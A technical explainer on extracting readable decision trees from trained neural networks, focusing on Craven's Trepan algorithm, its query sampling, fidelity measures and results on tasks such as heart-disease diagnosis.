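# Extracting decision trees from neural networks with queries drawn from a model of the data

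## Treating a neural network as an oracle for a decision-tree learner

Tree extraction describes a trained neural network by fitting a decision tree to the network's outputs. A neural network classifies an input by passing numbers through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The trained network can be very accurate, but its weights reveal little about which features matter or how they interact. A decision tree classifies an input with a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow.

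*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Craven wanted such descriptions because doctors who rely on a diagnostic system want to know how it reaches its conclusions, and because a readable model may expose a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed.

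A tree trained directly on the data is sometimes much less accurate than one extracted from a network. Craven and Shavlik compared the two in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, using the Cleveland heart-disease data, which has 303 patient records with 13 features each. Their networks classified 84.5% of unseen records correctly. Trees that their algorithm, Trepan, extracted from the networks reached 81.8%, while trees that C4.5, a standard learner, grew directly from the data reached 71.0%. The idea is still in use, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, lists Trepan as an early example of a "surrogate", a simple model fitted to the outputs of a "teacher".

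### How a learner grows a decision tree

Each internal node of a decision tree holds a test, such as whether a patient's cholesterol exceeds 200, and has a branch for each outcome. An input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches its test result at each internal node, and ends at a leaf, which gives its class label.

Most tree learners are greedy. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes one such learner, ID3. ID3's successor C4.5 and CART, a similar learner from statistics, work the same way. At the root, the learner picks the test that best separates the classes among all the examples, then divides the examples by outcome. It repeats this at each child, using only the examples that reached that child. Growth stops at a node when its examples all belong to one class or no useful test remains. C4.5 then prunes branches that seem to fit chance patterns in the training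 data.

"Best separates" needs a number. ID3 and C4.5 use entropy, which measures how mixed a set of examples is. If a share pₖ of the examples in a set S belongs to class k, then

H(S) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two classes, entropy is 1 bit for an even mix and 0 for a pure set. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, where each branch Sᵢ counts in proportion to its size:

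gain = H(S) − Σᵢ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) · H(Sᵢ)

By default, C4.5 uses a small variation on this, the gain ratio. CART's usual measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², the chance that two examples drawn at random from the set, with replacement, have different classes. It is also 0 for a pure set.

Take an invented node with ten patients, five with heart disease and five without, and two candidate tests.

| Test | Branch | Disease | Healthy | Entropy | Gini impurity |
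|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain on exercise | yes | 4 | 1 | 0.722 | 0.320 |
| Chest pain on exercise | no | 1 | 4 | 0.722 | 0.320 |
| Sex | male | 4 | 2 | 0.918 | 0.444 |
| Sex | female | 1 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.375 |

Before the split, entropy is 1 and Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting by chest pain leaves an average entropy of 0.722, a gain of 0.278. Splitting by sex leaves 0.875, a gain of 0.125. Gini impurity falls by 0.180 with chest pain and by 0.083 with sex, so either learner would choose chest pain.

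### Why the data run out

With so few patients, changing one record can remove chest pain's advantage over sex. Suppose one of the four diseased patients with chest pain had reported none. The branch with chest pain would then hold three diseased patients and one healthy one, and the branch without it would hold two diseased and four healthy. The gain would fall to 0.125, equal to the gain for sex. With a thousand patients in the same proportions, moving one record would lower the gain only from 0.278 to 0.276.

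Ordinary tree learning soon runs short of examples because every split divides them. A complete binary tree of depth five has 32 leaves, so the 303 heart-disease records would give each leaf about nine if they were spread evenly. In practice the spread is uneven, and some leaves get fewer. Craven and Shavlik describe this as a limitation of conventional learners, which often choose poor tests near the bottom of the tree because they have so few examples there. The shortage also limits how a learner can split on a continuous feature. C4.5 takes its candidate thresholds from the values present at the node, so with nine records it has at most eight to choose from.

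More patients would help, but somebody has to find and diagnose them. A trained network removes the need for the diagnosis because it can assign a class to any input in the right format, including a made-up patient, in one pass through its layers. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) makes the same argument more generally, saying that trees use data inefficiently and that a network can compensate by labelling a much larger set of inputs than it was trained on.

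### Membership queries

The formal version of this arrangement predates tree extraction. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that try to identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle that always answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner names an element and the oracle replies whether it belongs to the set. In one of her examples, the set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner submits a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the reply is no. Membership queries let the learner choose which hands to compare instead of relying on random examples.

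In tree extraction, the oracle is the trained network. A membership query gives it one complete input, and it returns its predicted class. Craven's goal was to learn the function the network computes, so the network's answer counts as correct even when, for example, it misdiagnoses a patient. Trepan therefore begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions.

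The learner uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model's internal structure makes no difference. Craven and Shavlik noted that their method would also work on a nearest-neighbour classifier, and *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents this independence as an advantage when architectures keep changing.

The network can label any input, but the learner must still choose which inputs to submit. Suppose a network with n yes/no features returns "disease" for exactly one combination of them. Angluin proved that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries to identify such a combination, or 1,048,575 for 20 features. Real networks are seldom this extreme, but the number of possible inputs still doubles with each added feature, so any practical number of queries covers only a small fraction of them.

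Angluin also considered a far more powerful query, the equivalence query, in which the learner submits a whole hypothesis and receives either a yes or an example on which it fails. Equivalence queries would be very useful to an extraction algorithm, but running a network on one input at a time cannot answer them. Her practical substitute was to test the hypothesis on inputs drawn at random from some distribution. A hypothesis that passes probably has a small error under that distribution, but it may fail badly on inputs that the distribution rarely produces.

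### Fidelity and accuracy

The usual score for an extracted tree is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true label. Write T for the tree, f for the network and D for a distribution over inputs:

fidelity = Pr over x drawn from D of [T(x) = f(x)]

Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease trees had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%, against the networks' accuracy of 84.5%. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, one of them must be right. The figures therefore imply that they disagreed on about 18 of the 303 patients, with the network right on roughly 13 and the tree on roughly 5. On another of their tasks, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the tree's accuracy of 87.6% was higher than its fidelity of 85.7%, so the tree must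 have been right in some cases where it disagreed with the network.

Accuracy matters more when the tree will replace the network as a readable classifier, and fidelity matters more when the tree is meant to show what the network does. In the second case, fidelity is most important on the network's mistakes, because an extracted model that corrects those errors can't be used to find them. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning networks into lists of rules, accordingly also reports fidelity on only the test cases that the network gets wrong.

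High fidelity does not guarantee that the tree has captured what made the network worth training. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how closely linear models could imitate regression networks, which predict a quantity instead of a class. Some of these models imitated their network closely but predicted the real outcome worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The same problem can occur with trees. If any sensible model would make the same predictions on 95% of the inputs, a tree can reach 95% fidelity while disagreeing with the network on every input where the network improves on simpler methods.

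Fidelity can be calculated only once D is specified, and the same tree and network can have different fidelity for different choices of D. In another invented example, a tree and a network disagree on every patient aged between 20 and 36 and agree on everyone else. If D spreads ages evenly between 20 and 100, fidelity is 80%. If D is the population of a heart clinic where one patient in a hundred is under 36, fidelity is 99%.

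Papers usually use held-out real data as a stand-in for D. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) defines the score for classification as the average agreement over a test set. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) scores copies of random forests (large collections of trees that vote) both on 3,000 points spread uniformly over the input space and on real test data. All the scores lay between 0.98 and 1.00, so the two values never differed by more than 0.02. This is limited reassurance that the choice of distribution doesn't matter, because the forests used five features, three of them binary, and the two scores can't differ much when a copy agrees with its forest almost everywhere.

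### Where the queries can come from

The choice of distribution affects the tree itself as well as its score. Bastani and colleagues make this explicit by writing Gini impurity in terms of queries. For the inputs that satisfy a set of conditions C, with x drawn from a distribution P, it becomes

Pr[C] · (1 − Σₖ Pr[f(x) = k | C]²)

Both factors depend on P, and so does entropy. If the oracle still labels 80% of patients with chest pain and 20% of those without it as diseased, but only one query in ten describes a patient with pain, the gain of the chest-pain test drops from 0.278 to 0.105. A greedy learner might well then prefer another test.

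The crudest way to generate queries is uniform sampling, in which every value in a feature's range is equally likely. This requires only the ranges, but when there are many features, most of the queries resemble no real case.

Sampling from the marginal distributions follows the data more closely. The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution without regard to the other features, and Trepan by default estimates one for each feature from the training examples. Each sampled value is then realistic, but the combinations may not be. For example, drawing age and years in employment independently will sometimes produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of service.

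A joint model, which describes how features vary together, can avoid such combinations if it fits well. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussian distributions, while *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* suggests neural generators. Fitting a joint model takes more data than fitting marginals, which is a drawback because the original problem was a shortage of data.

The learner can query the network with real unlabelled inputs, without a model of the data. Craven's examples are DNA sequences, which are plentiful but for which reliable labels are scarce, and robot sensor readings, which are easy to save in bulk. The supply is finite, though, and few inputs reach deep nodes, because an input must satisfy the path constraints, the test outcomes on the way down from the root. If one input in 32 reaches a given leaf, collecting a thousand there takes about 32,000 unlabelled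 inputs. A fitted model can often generate inputs that meet the constraints directly.

Some tasks have a simulator, a program that imitates the network's operating environment. Craven points to control problems, where a good simulator can generate as many realistic situations as the learner needs.

The learner can also work without new queries. The comparison tree in *NN2Rules* is a simplified Trepan trained only on the training inputs, relabelled by the network. This gives the learner the network's label for each record but still leaves it with nine records at the bottom of the tree. Craven tested Trepan without query instances, and with simpler data models, to measure how much the queries and the data model contribute.

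### Faithful everywhere, or where the data are

Uniform queries suit a tree that should match the network equally well across the whole input space, while the other sources suit one that should match it where real inputs occur. A tree of unlimited size could come close to both, but Craven and Shavlik capped theirs at 15 internal nodes to keep them readable. Under that cap, each test used on a region without patients leaves one fewer for regions with many. Craven expected that in many domains no concise tree would be faithful to the network throughout the input space, so he designed Trepan to concentrate on the parts where examples are likely.

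There are good reasons to want a tree that matches the network beyond the data distribution. A hospital may move the network to a younger population than the one that supplied its data, and a tree fitted to the old population was trained on little evidence of how the network behaves on the new one. An attacker who wants to copy a commercial model may want the whole function. For this case, Khouna and colleagues recover tree-based models exactly, over every possible input, using an oracle that returns not only a class but also the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Their method requires the target's boundaries to run parallel to the feature axes, as those of trees and forests do. A network's boundary can slope, and no finite tree of single-feature tests can reproduce a sloping boundary over continuous features exactly. Even with unlimited queries, a tree extracted from such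 a network will therefore make some errors, and the query distribution influences where they fall.

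## How Trepan grows a tree from queries

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists Trepan, short for "trees parroting networks", as the first algorithm of its kind. Its inventors had earlier built an extractor that produced if-then rules. That extractor used a more demanding query, in which the oracle reports whether every input in a region belongs to one class. This is hard to determine for a network with several layers, so Trepan uses only membership queries.

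Trepan is now mainly a historical starting point. According to the survey, Dancey and colleagues kept its sampling method but grew CART trees from the samples. *Concept Tree* (2019) keeps Trepan's way of expanding a tree but changes how the learner builds each test. In *Rule Extraction* (1999), Craven and Shavlik complained that the wider field had made less impact than it should have after nearly a decade of research.

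### The main loop

Craven and Shavlik's 1996 conference paper describes an early version of Trepan. Craven's thesis, from the same year, describes a revised version and reports more experiments. The thesis version works as follows.

1. The network relabels every training example.
2. Trepan creates the root and counts the training examples there. If there are fewer than a set minimum, it makes up the difference with query instances from its data model, which the network also labels.
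3. The root takes a class label from this combined sample and enters a queue of nodes awaiting expansion.
4. Trepan removes the most promising node from the queue, uses its sample to choose a test, and creates a child for each outcome.
5. Each child keeps the training examples that have its outcome. Trepan then draws a fresh batch of query instances that satisfy the child's path constraints, which brings the sample back up to the minimum.
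6. The child takes a class label from its sample. Unless the sample appears to contain only one class, the child joins the queue, and Trepan returns to step 4.

Growth ends when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

Craven set the minimum sample at each node to 10,000. In each of his heart-disease runs, he had about 245 of the 303 patients left for growing the tree after setting aside test and validation cases. The root therefore held roughly 245 real patients and 9,755 generated ones, and a node with nine real patients held 9,991 generated ones. His largest data set, of DNA sequences, had about 13,500 training examples, so its root needed no query instances. A tree with 31 internal nodes has 63 nodes, so it needs at most about 630,000 query instances.

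Step 5 avoids the shortage of examples that ordinary trees have near the bottom, but the training examples may still limit which thresholds Trepan can choose. Craven writes that the candidate thresholds for a continuous feature come from the training examples at the node, but his pseudocode passes the query instances to the routine that generates the candidates. If the text is right, the queries help Trepan choose among the candidate thresholds but don't add new ones.

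### Which node to expand next

A conventional learner can expand its nodes in any order and get the same tree, because it works from a fixed set of examples and decides whether to stop by looking at one node at a time. Trepan also has a limit on the total number of internal nodes, so the order determines where those nodes go. It scores each waiting node N by

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those inputs for which the node's current label matches the network's answer. Trepan estimates reach by multiplying the branch frequencies along the path. If half of all inputs take one branch and a fifth of those take the next, the node at the end of the second branch has a reach of 0.10.

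A node's score is the share of all inputs that reach it and on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose node A receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 95%, and node B receives 10% with a fidelity of 70%. A scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and B scores 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so Trepan expands B, even though it receives fewer inputs. Expanding B could therefore raise the tree's overall fidelity by at most three percentage points.

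The score measures how much room a node has for improvement, which may differ from how much a test would improve it. If the disagreements at B follow no simple pattern, a new test there will achieve little, while one good test at A might remove all of A's errors. Craven compared best-first growth with a version that added a whole level of the tree at a time, and the two had nearly the same fidelity in all six of his classification domains. In practice, best-first growth helps because it produces a tree of every size up to the limit, so the user can choose how much detail to accept.

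### Tests that combine several conditions

Trepan's tests can involve several features. An m-of-n test passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{chest pain, high cholesterol, male} passes for any patient with two or more of the three. A tree of single-feature tests needs five internal nodes to express the same test. The idea comes from ID2-of-3, a tree learner that Murphy and Pazzani (1991) described in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms*.

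There are far too many possible m-of-n tests to try them all, so Trepan builds one step by step. It starts with the single condition that has the highest information gain and considers two kinds of change:

- adding a condition and leaving m alone, which makes the test easier to pass;
- adding a condition and raising m by one, which makes it harder to pass.

For example, suppose a network takes three yes/no features a, b and c, with all eight combinations equally likely, and returns "disease" when at least two of them are present. The test "a" has a gain of 0.189 bits. Adding b gives either 1-of-{a, b}, which means "a or b", or 2-of-{a, b}, which means "a and b", and each has a gain of 0.311 bits. Adding c to 2-of-{a, b} with m unchanged gives 2-of-{a, b, c}, which separates the classes perfectly and has a gain of 1 bit.

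At every step, the thesis version keeps the two best tests found so far, which is beam search with a width of two. It uses a chi-squared test to reject any change that does not divide the sample in a significantly different way, since a long search can otherwise add many conditions that fit chance patterns. When the search ends, Trepan deletes conditions it can remove without lowering the gain.

The conference version kept only the best test. Craven defended the wider beam with the example of a target that holds when at least two of three features are absent. He argued that a search starting with "x₁ is present" instead of "x₁ is absent" would miss this target. The example does not work, because the search could still reach "at least two are present", which divides the inputs the same way with the branches swapped. A wider beam can help in other cases, where the best first step leads away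 from the best final test, but Craven found little sign of this in his experiments with ID2-of-3+, his improved version of ID2-of-3. Keeping two tests was more accurate in five of six domains, though the difference was never statistically significant, and keeping one was significantly more accurate in the sixth.

Trepan never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, which makes queries easier to generate. If one test above a node requires two of {a, b, c} and another requires two of {b, c, d}, the sampler has to find values that satisfy both at once. With many overlapping tests, this becomes a satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. If the tests share no features, the sampler can satisfy each one separately. Craven added that the restriction makes trees easier to read.

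Single-feature tests may still repeat a feature, as in one of Craven's heart-disease trees. Its root labels a patient healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold, including female sex, no chest pain on exercise and a normal result on a particular exercise test. If a patient meets fewer than four, the tree tests the exercise result again on its own and labels the patient diseased if it is abnormal. High fasting blood sugar is also one of the ten conditions, so it counts towards the healthy label. A doctor would probably question that, and could check it by changing the blood-sugar value in some patients' records and rerunning the network.

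### When a node becomes a leaf

If every input in a node's sample has the same label, further tests there may be pointless, but a small sample could be unanimous by luck. Trepan therefore calculates how many unanimous answers it needs. Let p be the true share of the most common class at the node, p̂ its share in a sample of n inputs, and z the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A standard lower confidence limit for p is

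p ≥ [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When the sample is unanimous, p̂ = 1. The square root then reduces to z/2n, the two terms in z²/2n cancel, and the limit becomes

p ≥ 1 / (1 + z²/n) = n / (n + z²)

Trepan requires this limit to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the share of exceptions it will tolerate. Setting n/(n + z²) equal to 1 − ε and solving for n gives the required number of answers, which Craven calls m_L:

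m_L = z²(1 − ε)/ε

Craven and Shavlik set both α and ε to 0.05. Then z is 1.645 and m_L is 2.706 × 19 = 51.4, so a node needs 52 unanimous answers. The formula is approximate. If 5% of inputs at a node were exceptions, 52 draws would still miss all of them about 7% of the time, and it would take 59 draws to bring this below 5%.

In the conference version, Trepan makes this check before drawing the larger sample used to choose a test, so the check can save many queries at a pure node. The thesis lowers α to 0.01, which raises m_L to 103 if ε stays at 0.05. However, in the thesis version, Trepan already has 10,000 labelled inputs at the node when it makes the check, and a single exception among them sends the node to the queue. A node with only one exception has a very low score, so Trepan is unlikely to expand it before reaching the size limit.

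Trepan also uses validation examples to select the tree with the highest fidelity from those it produced on the way to the limit. Finally, if all the leaves of a subtree have the same label, Trepan replaces the subtree with a single leaf. This makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

### Results in six domains

Craven tested the thesis version on six classification tasks. He chose tasks on which networks beat ordinary tree learners, since otherwise there would be little reason to extract a tree. The telephone task is to diagnose faults on local lines, NETtalk is to predict the stress of letters in English words, and voting is to infer the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. For the telephone task, the oracle was an ensemble of 20 networks that voted on each answer.

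Craven used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. For protein coding, he used four parts. He limited trees to 31 internal nodes. All figures in the table are percentages on test data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
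| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| NETtalk | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than those of both direct learners on every task except NETtalk. The advantage over both was statistically significant on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate, but its trees averaged 137 internal nodes, compared with 26 for Trepan's. Craven attributed most of the difference in accuracy to the limit he had set on the size of Trepan's trees.

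Fidelity was lowest on promoters, where the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features. A small tree cannot easily reproduce a weighted sum of that many features.

Craven did not measure how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, which makes the fidelity figures harder to interpret. The accuracies set an upper limit on that agreement, because two models disagree whenever only one of them is right. On heart disease, the network was right 9.9 percentage points more often than C4.5, so they agreed at most 90.1% of the time, well below Trepan's 96.0%. On voting, the limit is 97.5%, so the C4.5 tree, which was trained without the network, may have agreed with it at least as often as Trepan's tree did (96.8%).

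### Larger samples and longer tests

Craven and Shavlik had reported results on four of these tasks in the conference paper, using a minimum sample of 1,000, a limit of 15 internal nodes and C4.5's gain ratio instead of information gain. The next table compares the two sets of results. "Conditions" is the average number of conditions in a tree, counting every item in an m-of-n list.

| Task | Fidelity, paper | Fidelity, thesis | Accuracy, paper | Accuracy, thesis | Conditions, paper | Conditions, thesis |
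|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 23.8 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 20.8 | 29.7 |

Fidelity rose on all four tasks, but the trees contained more conditions. The number of internal nodes hardly changed, so the extra conditions made individual tests longer. On the promoter task, fidelity rose by 3.4 points and the number of conditions more than quadrupled, while accuracy stayed about the same. The larger sample is one likely cause of the longer tests, because with 10,000 inputs even a slight change to a test can pass the chi-squared check. But several settings changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one.

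C4.5's accuracy on heart disease also rose, from 71.0% to 74.6%, which reduced Trepan's lead from 10.8 points to 8.6.

Craven used a tree's size to measure how easy it is to understand, but did not test this on readers. On protein coding, Trepan's trees look very simple by this measure, with an average of 9 internal nodes against 153 for C4.5. But one of the coding trees in his appendix has two internal nodes that together list 41 conditions. Its root passes a DNA sequence if at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, each requiring that a particular three-letter "word" be present or absent. Three of them require the absence of the words that mark where a protein ends, so the test reflects some real biology. But a sequence can contain two of these stop words and still pass, because the test allows two conditions to fail. The other internal node requires 14 of 28 such conditions, and it is hard to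 see what a biologist would learn from it. *Concept Tree* tries to make m-of-n tests easier to interpret by building them from higher-level concepts.

### The exchange-rate network

Craven also applied Trepan to a network that other researchers had trained to forecast the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. The network took 69 features and predicted the size of the next day's change. Trepan works with classes, so Craven labeled each prediction as a rise or a fall.

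The extracted tree had 5 internal nodes and 14 conditions, while C4.5's tree had 103 internal nodes. On 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, the extracted tree 60.6% and C4.5's tree 52.8%. With so few days, none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a journal article on the same case, describes the tree in its abstract as equal to the network in predictive accuracy.

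Fidelity, however, was only about 80%, so the tree and the network disagreed on roughly 43 days despite their similar accuracy. Since their totals of correct predictions differed by only two, each must have been right on about half of those days. The tree reached nearly 80% fidelity with its first test, and further tests barely improved it.

Craven attributed the disagreements between the tree and the network to the fact that many of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall. He simulated trading on both sets of predictions and found that the tree's profits and losses closely followed the network's. This fits his explanation but does not establish it, because the profits depended on how far the exchange rate moved on the days when the two disagreed, and the rate could move a lot on days when the network's forecast was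 small.

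## How Trepan models the data and draws realistic queries

Trepan generates most of the patients in its heart-disease samples, so how it generates them largely determines which tests it chooses. It first estimates how often each value of each feature occurs. To generate a patient, it then draws one value per feature from these estimates, subject to the constraints on the path to the node.

In Craven and Shavlik's conference version, the oracle drew the queries. Trepan could send it a list of constraints instead of a complete input, and the oracle filled in the values at random before running the network. Craven's thesis separates the sampler from the oracle and lets the data model change from node to node.

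### One distribution per feature

For a discrete feature, Trepan sets each value's probability to the fraction of training examples that have it. If 80 of 245 patients have chest pain on exercise, each generated patient has it with a probability of 80/245, or about 33%. A value that never occurs in the training examples has a probability of zero, so no query contains it.

Counting works badly for a continuous feature, because many values occur only once and the values between them never occur. Trepan uses a kernel density estimate instead, which places a narrow bell curve on each training value and averages the curves. If the m training examples have the values μ₁ to μₘ, the estimated density at x is

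f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ [1/(σ√(2π))] · exp(−(x − μⱼ)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/√m

To draw a value from this estimate, a program can pick a training example at random and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its value.

The formula printed in the thesis has a different exponent, −((x − μⱼ)/2σ)², which equals −(x − μⱼ)²/4σ². The area under that curve is √2, or about 1.41, so it is not a probability density. The standard exponent appears in John and Langley (2013), *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers* (first published in 1995), which Craven cites for the method's properties. This is probably only a printing error. If Trepan had used the printed exponent, its bell curves would have been about 41% wider.

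With enough data, the estimate converges to the feature's true distribution. According to John and Langley, this requires σ to shrink to zero as m grows, but slowly enough that mσ keeps growing. A width of 1/√m meets both conditions, since mσ is then √m.

This width does not depend on the feature's units. With 245 patients, σ is 0.064. That adds noise of about 6% of the range to a feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but almost none to cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, so the generated cholesterol values would be near-copies of the recorded ones. Craven expected the estimates to become smooth and nearly Gaussian when data are scarce. With nine examples, σ is 1/3, so this holds only if the feature's values lie within about one unit of each other.

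John and Langley used kernel estimates with the same width in a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, and compared them with fitting a single bell curve to each feature. Kernels raised accuracy from 42.9% to 66.2% on a task of identifying types of glass, but lowered it from 83.3% to 80.0% on the Cleveland heart-disease data that Craven also used. Classifying patients differs from generating them, but the result is a reason not to assume the kernel estimate describes those patients well.

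### What independent features leave out

Trepan draws each feature separately, so its queries do not preserve the correlations between features. Suppose that two symptoms each occur in half of all patients and always occur together. Independent draws would give half of the generated patients only one of the two symptoms, which no real patient has. With five such pairs of symptoms, only one query in 32 would be realistic. More training data would not help, because the marginal distributions in this example are already exactly right.

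Craven partly remedies this with local data models. At a node below the root, Trepan can re-estimate every marginal distribution from only the training examples that reach the node. If the root tests for the first symptom, all the training examples on its "yes" branch also have the second, so every patient generated there from the local model has it too. This preserves the link between the two symptoms at that node, although Trepan still draws them independently.

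Local models capture a dependence between two features only to the extent that the tests above the node account for it. If two features depend on each other but neither is strongly related to any feature tested so far, Trepan will still draw their values independently. Local models also don't help at the root, where Trepan has to choose the first test using marginals from the whole training set.

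### When Trepan adopts a local model

A local model may be worse than the one it replaces because it is built from fewer examples. If nine patients reach a node and none of them has high blood sugar, no query drawn from a local model there would have high blood sugar. Trepan therefore uses a local model only when the training examples at the node differ significantly from those at the nearest ancestor that has its own model. Otherwise, it uses the ancestor's model.

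Trepan makes this comparison separately for each unconstrained feature (one that no test above the node restricts). For discrete features it uses a chi-squared test, which compares how often each value occurs in the two sets. For continuous features it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each set that lies below each value and finds the largest difference. Trepan adopts the local model if at least one feature differs significantly between the two sets.

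Testing many features raises the chance that one of them will differ by luck. Trepan therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall significance level α by the number of tests n. Craven set α at 0.10, which is fairly lenient, because the correction is cautious. The heart disease data has 13 features, so after a split on one feature there are 12 left to compare, each at a level of 0.10/12, or about 0.0083. The thesis has two misprints here. It gives the corrected level as n/α instead of α/n, and it reverses the inequality that decides the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

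Suppose 98 of the 245 patients at the root (40%) have a particular symptom, compared with 36 of the 60 at a child node (60%). The chi-squared statistic is 7.83. For a yes/no feature, the usual threshold at the 0.0083 level is 6.96, so Trepan would adopt the local model. However, Craven specifies one more degree of freedom than is usual for this test, which raises the threshold to 9.58, and Trepan would then keep the root's model. Because the 60 patients are among the 245, the comparison also understates how much they differ from the rest. Both details make Trepan less likely to adopt local models than the nominal level of 0.10 suggests.

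For a continuous feature, the gap would have to reach about 23 percentage points at a node with 60 patients and about 53 points at one with nine. So small nodes will usually inherit a model from higher in the tree, as Craven intended.

### Drawing an input that reaches a given node

Craven calls the sampling procedure DrawInstance. Sampling is simple when each test on the path to a node involves a single feature. For a node that patients reach by having chest pain and cholesterol above 200, DrawInstance sets chest pain to "yes", draws cholesterol from the part of its distribution above 200, and draws the other 11 features as usual.

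An m-of-n test is harder to handle because an input can pass it in several ways. DrawInstance first applies the single-feature constraints. It then picks one of the test's conditions at random, favoring the more probable ones, and adds it as a constraint. It repeats this until the constraints guarantee that m conditions are true. To generate an input that fails the test, it guarantees that n − m + 1 conditions are false. Finally, it draws each feature's value from what remains of that feature's distribution.

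Craven illustrates DrawInstance with two features. The first, x₁, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the second, x₂, is true half the time. To reach the node, an input must have x₁ above 0.4 and must pass the test 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂ = true}.

1. It restricts x₁ to values between 0.4 and 1.
2. It calculates the probability of each condition. One third of the remaining range of x₁ lies below 0.6, so the first condition has a probability of 1/3. The second has a probability of 1/2.
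3. It scales these so that they add up to 1, which gives probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5, and picks a condition. In Craven's example, it picks x₂ = true.
4. It draws x₁ from between 0.4 and 1, and gets 0.65. The generated input is x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = true.

### Why the draws do not match the model

When each constraint involves a single feature, this procedure draws from the joint distribution of the features given that the constraints hold, because restricting one independent feature does not affect the others. Craven claims this is true in general, but it is false for m-of-n tests. He does not check the claim against his example, but the exact probabilities are easy to calculate.

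With x₁ restricted to values above 0.4, an input from the data model passes the test with probability 1 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 and meets both conditions with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 25% of the inputs that pass should meet both, but 40% of DrawInstance's draws do. It can pick x₁ < 0.6 and then happen to draw x₂ = true (2/5 × 1/2 = 20%), or pick x₂ = true and then happen to draw x₁ below 0.6 (3/5 × 1/3 = 20%).

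| Inputs at the node | Exact share | DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 25% | 40% |
| Only x₁ < 0.6 holds | 25% | 20% |
| Only x₂ = true holds | 50% | 40% |
| x₁ < 0.6 in total | 50% | 60% |
| x₂ = true in total | 75% | 80% |

DrawInstance can start from either condition, so it double-counts inputs that meet both. The same problem arises in DNF counting, which estimates the probability that at least one of several clauses is true. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) describes standard algorithms that also begin by picking a clause in proportion to its probability, making it true, and drawing the remaining variables as usual. They then correct for the double counting by giving an input that satisfies L clauses a weight of 1/L. In Craven's example, halving the weight of the inputs that meet both conditions turns shares of 40%, 20% and 40% into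 the exact 25%, 25% and 50%.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes another correction, by Karp and Luby, that counts a draw only if the clause picked is the first in the list that the input satisfies. Here that means discarding an input if DrawInstance picked x₂ = true but x₁ also came out below 0.6. This removes one draw in five, and the remaining draws follow the exact distribution.

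### The error grows with longer tests

The errors in Craven's example are modest, but his real trees contain much longer tests, such as the four-of-ten test at the root of the heart-disease tree. Suppose the ten conditions in such a test involve independent features and each holds half the time. About 25% of the inputs that pass should meet exactly four conditions. DrawInstance guarantees four and draws the other six at random, so an input meets exactly four only if all six fail, which happens 1.6% of the time. On average, the generated inputs meet 7 conditions, compared with 5.5 under exact sampling.

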